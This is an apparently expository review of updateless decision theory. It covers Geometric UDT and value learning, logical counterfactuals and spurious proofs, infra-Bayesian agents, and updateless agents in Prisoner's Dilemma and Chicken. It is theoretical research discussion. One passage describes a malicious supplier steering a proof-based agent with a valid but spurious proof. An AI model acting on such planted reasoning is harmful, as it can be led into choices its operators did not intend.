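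Soto thinks that Demski wants the agent to have the benefits of both commitment and learning when the two conflict. If the agent revises its prior after learning which beliefs it endorses, somebody could punish it for that revision, just as a predictor can punish it for looking at the coin. Demski replied that the agent could accept such offers some of the time, and so get part of the benefit of commitment without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto answered that the agent would still have to choose one benefit or the other each time. They may not disagree about much. Soto is right about any single choice, but a policy for many choices can favor commitment in some and learning in others, though it is difficult to find a principled way to divide them.

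Demski gives a toy example based on Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. The rule selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose the agent has $500, the predictor will visit five times about one coin, and each side of the coin counts as a party that would get nothing without an agreement.

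| Payments | Final wealth after tails | Final wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent pays twice. Ordinary UDT pays all five times, since that gives the highest average. But the bargaining result depends on assuming that each side would get nothing without an agreement. If the agent would instead keep its $500, the heads side could only lose from a bargain, so the agent would never pay. Demski acknowledges that the predictor's victim has nothing to gain from such a bargain taken alone.

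### Puppies and rainbows

Demski returned to bargaining because of a conflict between UDT and value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from evidence instead of having its goals written down in advance. Such learning seems to require updating. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, cousin_it argued that UDT has no trouble with this, because a UDT agent will choose a policy of finding out what people want and acting on the answer whenever that policy is best. Demski agreed that this is often true, and *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) works through a case where it is true and another where it isn't.

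Suppose that people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that a powerful AI will discover which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with what people value is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the other thing is worth nothing. In the first version, people care only about the world they are in. In the second, they care equally about both possible worlds, so people who love puppies also want puppies in the world where people love rainbows.

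| Policy | Expected value, own world only | Expected value, both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, UDT makes what people want, as cousin_it said. In the second, always making rainbows has an even chance of being worth 200, so UDT makes rainbows everywhere. Even after the AI learns, within seconds, that people love puppies, it fills the universe with rainbows.

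Demski calls values of the second sort "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Facts in one world can reflect what happens in another, as when someone simulates it in detail, so these values can matter even though people who love puppies can hardly observe a world that doesn't exist. Mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds, so anyone who cares about what happens inside certain computations, whether or not a machine ever runs them, already has values of this kind. We could tell the AI to give such values no probability, but Demski thinks human values may be like this.

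His remedy, Geometric UDT, treats the hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do. The AI then picks the policy π that maximises

∏ (EU(π | *h*) − EU(fallback | *h*))

where the product runs over the hypotheses *h*, and EU(π | *h*) is the expected utility of the policy if *h* is true. The policy has to leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback would.

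In the example, the fallback is to make whatever people turn out to value, which is worth 90 if they love puppies and 100 if they love rainbows. The bargain excludes always making rainbows because that would reduce the 90 to zero. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, because every extra puppy in either world replaces some rainbows. A trade would require some difference between the worlds. If rainbows were unusually easy to make in the puppy lovers' world, and puppies in the rainbow lovers' world, the results might be better under both hypotheses if the agent made in each world what people in the other valued.

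Demski points out that the resulting policy still maximises expected utility under what he calls a fair prior, though not under the agent's actual prior. With his numbers, the fair prior would give the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent. All four policies then have the same expected value, so making what people want becomes permissible but not required.

One reader of *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was correct in the second version. The reader reasoned that if it makes no difference under either set of values which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be right if the even odds fully described what people want. If the odds instead represent people's uncertainty about their own true values, he argued, Geometric UDT is better by those true values, whatever they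 are.

That claim holds only in comparison with an updateful AI. Compared with ordinary UDT, Geometric UDT does better if people love puppies (90 against 0) and worse if they love rainbows in both worlds (100 against 200). It protects against the possibility that the AI ignores what people value altogether. Someone who wants the highest expected value will think it gives up too much for this protection, and the example doesn't show that they would be mistaken. Many people would still accept the tradeoff, because they don't want an AI to gamble with everything they care about when it could find out what that is.

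Another reader suggested telling the AI to match its output to what it observes people valuing in its own world, without trying to promote those values everywhere. That would restore the first version of the example, but it would be the wrong instruction if people's values extend beyond that world.

Demski admits a more serious failure. If one hypothesis about human values is the exact opposite of another, any change that raises a policy's score under one lowers it under the other, so an acceptable policy must leave both scores unchanged. Their gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero, however large the gains under every other hypothesis. Geometric UDT becomes indifferent between the fallback and policies that are clearly better. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common when designers use machine learning to generate the hypotheses, no policy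 can improve on the fallback without scoring worse under some hypothesis. He suggests ruling out losses only under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but he hasn't said how to choose one.

The method also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If heads and tails are both possible under each hypothesis about values, paying Nesov's predictor raises expected utility under every hypothesis, and the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the heads hypothesis $100 below its fallback, and the agent refuses. Somebody therefore still has to decide which facts the agent should be updateless about, and Soto says no formula can make that decision for all priors.

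### Selfish agents

None of these proposals allows for indexical values like those of the woman in Bomb, who cares about herself in particular. Dai thinks that people seem to have such values but tend to give them up on reflection.

Suppose a machine will copy Ann tonight, and one copy will wake up in a red room and the other in a blue room. The copy in the red room will be able to give up $10 so that the copy in the blue room receives $100. Ann could wake up as either copy, so tonight, even if she is selfish, she would like to bind herself to giving up the money. But tomorrow the selfish Ann in the red room will see that the $100 goes to somebody else, and she will keep her $10. So if Ann could rewrite her values tonight, she would make them less selfish.

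Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes one possible agent with such values. It starts out caring about everybody and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. After heads, this agent no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen tails, so it refuses to pay Nesov's predictor. But before the toss it would have wanted to change itself into an agent that pays. An agent whose goals contained a detailed description of one person could be stably selfish on that person's behalf, but nobody is born with such a description in their brain. One reader objected that Dai was using "selfish" to mean little more than "not updateless", when it normally describes someone who puts himself ahead of his neighbours. The objection is right about normal usage, but the example of Ann involves selfishness in that sense too.

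Dai has said that UDT "solves" this problem (his quotation marks) only by assuming that agents don't have such values. One reply is that a quarrel between copies is like one between the person who sets the alarm clock and the person who turns it off, and that rational copies would negotiate until they agreed. This explains why an agent would want to stop having indexical values, but it doesn't give the Ann in the red room a reason to give up her $10 if the negotiation never took place.

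### The prior as a measure of caring

Dai puts the weights of the possible worlds in the utility function, so they can be read as how much the agent cares about what happens in each world, rather than as beliefs. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski remarks that probabilities under UDT feel more like such a "caring measure".

On this reading, an updateless agent knows that the coin landed heads. It pays because it still cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails, and learning which world it is in is no reason to stop caring about the other. The objection that UDT ignores evidence is then much weaker.

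But this reading has problems too. If the weights are only preferences, there is nothing wrong with an agent that cares enormously about Lizard World, and we can only say that we don't share its tastes. We also can't solve this by having the agent care about only a few sensible worlds. If it turned out to live in one of the others, nothing that happened there would matter to it, so every policy for that world would seem equally good. Dai himself has doubts about where such preferences are supposed to come from. UDT turns disputes about anthropic probabilities, such as between halfers and thirders, into differences in what people care about, and he has wondered whether this answers the question or only avoids it.

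Wyeth disagrees with Dai's view that the caring should by default extend to every mathematical structure, and the two argued about it at length. Dai argues mainly from simplicity. A program that runs every possible program in turn can be very short, probably shorter than one that produces only our universe. If simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, the hypothesis that everything exists deserves a lot. He adds that this hypothesis would explain why the laws of physics seem suited to life.

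Wyeth replies that program length is a good guide for making predictions, but using it to decide what exists confuses a tool for reasoning with the world. Anyone who believes that everything exists must also say where in it we are, and Wyeth thinks this takes about as much information as the theory saved. He also doubts that physicists know enough about universes with other constants to say that life couldn't arise there. He still put the probability of something like Dai's picture at about a third, but expected that a much better-informed reasoner could dismiss it. Dai couldn't see how, since no observation seems able to count against it. Neither persuaded the other, though Wyeth said the discussion had moved his intuitions slightly in Dai's direction.

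In practice, Wyeth would have an agent use everything it knows now to choose a policy, then commit to it from that point on. The agent would give up whatever it could have gained from forecasts that predictors had already made, but it wouldn't have to act on beliefs it held when it knew less.

If Dai is right, the tails world is as real as the heads world, and so is the person in it who receives the $10,000. An agent that cares about that person and thinks the forecast depends on its own choice then has a reason to pay that doesn't require it to disregard anything it has seen. This makes the updateless answer much easier to accept for a coin toss. It doesn't help with the digit of pi, because no mathematical structure contains a world in which that digit is odd.

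## Whether an agent can say what would follow from a different choice

The difficulty with the digit of pi also affects the agent's own choice. A UDT agent is a fixed program, so the one output it returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. To choose, the agent has to consider what would happen if it returned each available output. For all but one of them, this means supposing something contradictory. A claim about what would follow from such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

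Dai left it to the agent's "mathematical intuition" to judge what would follow from each choice. Conditional probability is the natural way to do this, but it requires dividing by the probability of the action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent certain it won't take an action would have to divide zero by zero to evaluate that action.

If the agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, it can calculate what would follow from each one without dividing by zero, but the result can still be absurd. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. The agent reasons that if it takes the better action, it is probably damaged and will have to pay for an expensive reset, so it judges the better action to be worse.

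### Taking five dollars instead of ten

One precise version of UDT uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent, A, has its own source code and that of a world-program, U. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns *a*, then U returns *u*", and takes the action with the highest proven utility. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an advantage of this method is that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies and predictors are, because a proof about what U returns has to take them into account.

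The weakness is that an "if" statement in formal logic is true whenever its condition is false, so any outcome can be said to follow from an action the agent doesn't take.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent can take either $5 or $10 and U returns the amount taken. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect it never to find such a proof.

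Löb's theorem shows that it does. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. In the argument, P is the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. An agent that searches for long enough will find a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it will take the $5.
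3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, as an "if" statement with a false first half.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The formal system can work this out from the source code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The agent has therefore made no logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong exactly when it has enough time to find the proof.

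The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. A less contrived agent would look for any proof of what each action pays, then take the better action. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here, because the real payoffs are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too. Rewriting U in a convoluted way, without changing what it does, would lengthen the proofs of the real payoffs but hardly change the spurious ones.

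An outsider could also exploit this weakness, which *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing. The paper describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives about which action is best. A malicious supplier can give it a valid but spurious proof.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair comes from Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it. The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) follows three steps:

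1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would result from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. A proof that the agent won't take some action would cause it to take that action, which would make the proof's conclusion false. If the system proves only truths, there can be no such proof. In the five-and-ten problem, U's code is enough to prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If the system also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The first step rules out any proof of that, so the agent takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

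This method requires the agent to know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do. An earlier version set a maximum length for proofs, but the limit was arbitrary. Soares and Fallenstein accept an oracle because they want to define the best choice, not to write a program that anyone could run.

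Another repair is to fix the order in which the agent looks for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have an oracle and know which utility they will check first for each action. If the agent starts by looking for a proof that taking $5 yields a utility of 5 and a proof that taking $10 yields 0, it takes the $5. If it starts both searches with a utility higher than any it could actually get, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that starting every search with the best conceivable outcome is the only order that guarantees the best result when the payoffs could be anything. This is another form of playing chicken, because the agent would assign the highest utility to any action it had ruled out.

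Benson-Tilsen isn't very happy with this solution. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. It could be adapted so that the agent immediately takes any action it gives a probability of zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

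Soares and Fallenstein also search for the best outcomes first. Their procedure works when it evaluates its own choice, but it can fail when it evaluates another program's. Suppose High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. The proof system can prove that the program doesn't return Medium, so it can also prove that returning Medium would yield 3, and the procedure may recommend Medium. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The procedure also needs proofs of definite outcomes, which may not exist in a world with chance events or with other agents that search for proofs about this one.

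Some of Slepnev's readers hoped for a simple test to identify spurious conditionals, such as whether the shortest proof of a conditional works by disproving its first half. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case that doesn't depend on disproving the first half. The agent gets 5 for option 2. For option 1, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 only if the axioms prove that it gets 10 for doing so.

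Mathematicians believe that the axioms are consistent, so option 1 would pay 10. But the agent would take it only after finding a proof that it paid 10. Such a proof would amount to a proof that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. The axioms can therefore prove that option 1 would pay 0, and the agent settles for 5. Playing chicken wouldn't help, because the axioms can't prove that the agent won't take option 1.

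### Learning by experiment

An agent could instead learn what its actions lead to by sometimes trying them at random. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. But the result of an unexpected act can differ from the result of being an agent that does it regularly. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy, but may overlook or forgive a single random theft, so an agent that learned from its experiments could wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy.

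People easily take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Someone who knows she will take it may believe something silly about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still chooses correctly. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that we don't understand how we compare our options, even when the answer is obvious. They don't expect real machines to get stuck on it.

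The answer is obvious to us partly because we look at the problem from outside, so we can put one agent into it, then another, and see which does better. Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could do this too, by replacing itself in U with each possible policy. But someone must first have marked every place in the world where the agent's choice matters, including inside predictors. Finding those places was part of what the search for proofs was supposed to do.

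### What counts as running the same function

Philosophers raise a similar objection without formal proofs. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's followers supposed in this way that FDT made a different recommendation, they could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars and that it would contain a round square. He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would still be coherent, because the agent would have to remain certain of elementary arithmetic while denying something that follows from it.

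In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he ends up with a world that has no atoms and nothing of value, which doesn't help an agent choose between boxes. He says that until someone explains what else to imagine, functional decision theory (FDT) is more a "promissory note" than a decision theory.

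MacAskill's other objection concerns what it means for an agent and a predictor to run the same function. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm would then depend on how we choose to read its symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

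One LessWrong reader replied that the two calculators clearly have the same structure. Demski answered more broadly that he needs facts about which computation a physical system is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. But he agreed that most accounts of computation have the awkward result that almost any physical process runs a huge number of algorithms at once. In MacAskill's example, some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, so supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy too.

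The calculator example is less of a problem for Dai's UDT than for FDT. Dai's agent doesn't have to decide whether two machines run the same algorithm, because what one calculator shows determines what the other shows under either reading of the minus sign. This answers the objection about notation, but the agent still has to suppose that its program returns an output that it doesn't actually return.

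MacAskill objects that a tiny change can turn a regularity into a predictor and so change what FDT recommends. In his example, a brain condition makes people inclined to take one box and also, through some blind mechanism, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that somebody checks for the condition and puts the money in by hand. If she counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box, though little else has changed. We can then imagine a series of people who understand less and less of what they are doing, and FDT's recommendation has to change at some point in the series.

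Demski answers that CDT's advice can change just as suddenly, for instance when there is a small change to a coin that decides which of two causal structures the agent is in. This is a good reply to the complaint about sudden changes, but it doesn't settle where in MacAskill's series the forecast starts to depend on the agent's function. One could reasonably say that the forecast never does, because the woman only looks for a brain condition.

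Dai also worries that he doesn't know how humans should reason about their connections with other agents, since they can't inspect their own source code. For an agent that has its source code, this connection is a well-defined mathematical question. Lacking that access has one advantage, since a person who can't work out her choice in advance is unlikely to find a spurious proof about it. If Neal is right that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate people, causal reasoning would be enough, and they might not need logical counterfactuals. He adds that if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, it may be best to choose at random.

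### Choosing a rule instead of an act

Schwarz wonders why FDT's followers don't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That could be true even of an agent who in fact takes two. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers a formal setting for this idea. A mechanised causal graph gives each variable a second node for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism behind an agent's decision is its decision rule, and an accurate forecast depends on this rule. The theories then differ in what they calculate:

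- CDT: E(U | do(decision), observations)
- EDT: E(U | decision, observations)
- FDT: E(U | do(decision rule))

FDT differs from CDT in choosing a rule and in ignoring observations. An agent needs both changes to take only one box in transparent Newcomb. If it chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the million, it would treat the money as settled and take both boxes.

The graphs also resolve a puzzle about whether transparent Newcomb is possible. In some versions, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take just that box. An agent could then resolve to take both boxes if it sees the million and only the second box if it doesn't, which would make every forecast wrong. The problem disappears if the predictor instead forecasts part of the agent's rule, such as what the agent would do if it saw the million.

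Combining these choices gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

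Updateless CDT takes one box because the graph treats the agent's rule as a cause of the forecast. A causal theorist who thinks the agent chooses its rule after the forecast would say the choice comes too late to affect what is in the box. Even with the graph's assumption, the agent defects against its copy, because changing its own rule doesn't physically change the copy's.

FDT cooperates with the copy, but only by using a graph of logical connections, and nobody can yet say how an agent would discover these connections from observation or experiment. Updateless EDT gives the same answers in all three problems without such a graph, using only the correlations between agents' rules and their results. The paper therefore suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, although the two seem to give different answers in cases like the gene that causes both smoking and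 cancer.

Ignoring observations also saves EDT from a trick that Soares and Fallenstein describe. An AI that invests in a company thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly, asks it for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is one and the AI would refuse. Once the request arrives, EDT recommends paying, because refusing would be evidence of a scandal. But under the prior probability of a scandal, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million, so an updateless EDT agent refuses.

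This seems the most practical way to avoid logical counterfactuals, as long as the agent is unsure which rule it follows. If the agent works out its rule with certainty, every other rule has probability zero, and it has to divide zero by zero again.

### Planning for the worst environment

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and the researcher who writes as Diffractor, starts from a different problem. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that the real world is more complex than any model an agent could hold, so none of the agent's hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore use hypotheses that describe the world only partly. It may have a credal set instead of one probability distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines a credal set as a closed convex set of distributions, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.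 The agent picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value. For example, if it knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball is between 40 and 60 per cent, it will pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on red.

The agent can also pair each policy with its own set of possible environments. In Newcomb's problem, one environment goes with a policy of taking one box and another with a policy of taking both. The agent can then compare the policies without supposing that its program returns something other than what it actually returns. But someone still has to supply the pairing, or the agent has to learn it.

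The theory resembles UDT in how it handles observations. When an agent sees something that rules out part of its plan, it adds the expected value of that part to a running total instead of discarding it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the original plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems with a limited number of outcomes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held either $10 or nothing. The agent chose how often to take one box, and the predictor read this policy and forecast the choice with an accuracy *α* between 0.5 (pure guessing) and 1. Always taking one box earns an average of 10*α* dollars, and always taking both earns an average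 of 11 − 10*α*.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The agent found the best policy throughout this range. It took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above. But the researchers had given it that accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, and they say it had nothing to learn. In its model of the world, the forecast already depended on its policy. A causal theorist would dispute that dependence if the forecast came before the choice. EDT would also have chosen the best policy, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it would have done so for the wrong reason.

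Planning for the worst can also lead to worse results. In another experiment, the option that usually gave a higher reward could also cause a disastrous loss in some worlds. When most worlds were dangerous, a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. But the infra-Bayesian agent fell short of the best possible result by a median of 39.6 points when most worlds were safe, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

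Kosoy has said that a version of the theory that treats the agent as separate from its environment doesn't need access to source code, which would answer Dai's worry about humans. Dai still considers most of these problems far from solved. A more informative experiment would test whether an infra-Bayesian agent facing a predictor could discover, without being told, that the forecast depends on its policy.

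## Whether updateless agents do well among other agents

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which has no stake in the result, most other agents have their own goals and may be reasoning about an updateless agent while it reasons about them. UDT's supporters start with its most appealing result in such settings, which comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program.

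In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple form of the dilemma. Each of two players cares only about its own utility, and can either raise it by one or raise the other player's by three. If the larger gain is two instead of three, one player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

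In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so followers of CDT defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

UDT removes the conflict when the players are copies. Both run the same algorithm on the same input, so they must return the same output. The algorithm compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. EDT cooperates too, so this success isn't unique to UDT.

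For players who aren't copies, let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and *b* the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*b*, so UDT cooperates only when *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. If the other player's choice has no connection with its own, UDT defects, as CDT does. UDT's supporters hope that the connection would still be strong enough for cooperation between agents whose code differs slightly, but whether it would be depends on the mathematical intuition that Dai left undefined.

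### A few defectors among many cooperators

Dai has long been troubled by how UDT agents do in a mixed population. Suppose that 90 per cent of agents follow UDT and the rest follow CDT. They are paired at random to play once, and nobody can tell which kind of agent the other is. If the UDT agents cooperate, each has a 90 per cent chance of meeting another cooperator, so they average 1.8. They would get only 1 if they all defected, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8.

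| Share of UDT agents | UDT agents' average | CDT agents' average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | – |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 0% | – | 1 |

While the UDT agents cooperate, CDT agents score exactly 1 point more than they do, because both benefit equally often from a partner's cooperation and CDT agents also keep the point that cooperators give up. Once UDT agents make up less than half the population, cooperating no longer benefits them, so they defect and score the same as everyone else. UDT therefore gains nothing as a minority, whereas CDT does very well as one. If agents with lower scores gradually died out, CDT would spread until cooperation collapsed. Training may sometimes favour CDT too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that a language model became somewhat more sympathetic to CDT after training in similar games.

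Dai thinks this weakens one of the main arguments for UDT, that other agents would want to become updateless. In his first version of the puzzle, from 2009, a designer submits an AI to a game with two existing AIs that follow timeless decision theory. The host picks two of the three at random to play, without telling them whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. The existing AIs know what the designer has submitted. If it follows CDT, each of them has an even chance of facing the other, so they expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. They cooperate, and the designer's AI gets 6 when it plays. An AI that followed timeless decision theory would have got only 5, so even a designer who accepted that theory would submit an AI that follows CDT.

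Yudkowsky replied that the existing AIs could refuse to cooperate whenever the designer submitted a CDT agent, which would remove the reward for submitting one. But that works only if someone chooses the agent's decision theory and can respond to the incentive. Vladimir Slepnev imagined a child, Bob, who grows up among timeless agents, looks like the others, and follows CDT because of a random mutation. Nobody chose Bob's decision theory, so the others can't deter anyone from choosing it.

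One defence of UDT is that Bob has the usual advantage of a hidden defector, who knows that his choice isn't linked to other people's while they think it is. Dai answers that nobody in his puzzle is deceived, since everyone knows how many CDT agents there are. The UDT agents still cooperate, because the alternative is worse for them.

Another reading is that a small group is exploiting a large one. If each of two groups could coordinate its members' choices and cared only about its own average, the larger would cooperate and the smaller would defect, whatever theories they followed. Dai objects that the roles aren't interchangeable, because a UDT minority among CDT agents gains nothing. In a variant, everyone is a UDT agent, but 99 per cent are in blue rooms and 1 per cent are in red rooms. An agent that was updateless about its room would compare policies before learning the colour. Cooperating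 everywhere is worth 2 and defecting only in red rooms is worth 1.99, so it would cooperate in both, even though the agents in red rooms could reason that they are few enough to defect safely. A minority of UDT agents therefore can't usually exploit a UDT majority in the way that CDT agents can.

Yudkowsky compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard can win against agents who can't tell that they are facing it, but this doesn't make it more rational. He was wary of this argument, because cardboard with "take only one box" written on it would also earn more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he counted that result against CDT. One-boxers who ask why two-boxers aren't rich have to explain why UDT agents are poorer here, and causal theorists who rejected that question can't now use it against UDT.

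The puzzle refutes the claim that every agent would do better by adopting UDT. It doesn't show that UDT agents choose badly, because they can get only 1.8 or 1, and they take 1.8. Only agents whose defection wouldn't lead the others to defect could get 2.8.

Timeless agents can still lose when everyone's code is readable and defectors can't hide. *Decision theory paradox* describes contests in which they do well in pairs but lose in groups of three to "CliqueBots", programs that cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. In a population of CliqueBots, timeless agents and programs that always defect, the CliqueBots eventually outnumber the others by any margin. Two timeless agents may find it worthwhile to cooperate even when the third player benefits without contributing, whereas CliqueBots never help an outsider this way.

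### Racing to commit

Dai also noticed that an agent can do worse because it can think more. Suppose two similar agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. Once it has calculated the first agent's move, nothing it does makes that move more or less likely, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. They might have cooperated if the second agent had had less computing power. Yudkowsky's guiding intuition is that extra computing power, knowledge or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent, but Dai couldn't see how to prevent that harm here.

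The problem is worse in the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel will win, as long as the other driver still has his. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself before learning what the others will do.

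In a game of Chicken, an agent can have the advantage of committing first even if it acts later. An agent that can simulate its opponent may learn today that the opponent will go straight tomorrow, and then its best response is to swerve. An opponent that foresees this has a reason to go straight. So each agent has a reason to settle its own policy before thinking much about the other, even though thinking would tell it whether a crash was coming.

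An updateless agent has no need to throw out a steering wheel, because it will keep to its policy anyway. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments all at once. Whether they turn out well depends on the prior. Suppose a driver gives probability *s* to an opponent who will learn of her commitment and yield, and 1 − *s* to one who has already committed to going straight. If two drivers who wait both swerve, then

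- committing to go straight is worth *s* − 10(1 − *s*)
- waiting to see what the other driver does is worth −(1 − *s*)

Committing is better when *s* is more than 0.9. At 0.95, committing has an expected payoff of 0.45, compared with −0.05 for waiting. But if both drivers start with this prior, both commit and both get −10, the worst outcome in the game, even though each followed the policy that looked best before she learned anything. Two drivers who knew they were exact copies would avoid this, because each would realise that if she committed, so would the other. The danger is greatest for agents that differ, or that commit before finding out how alike they are.

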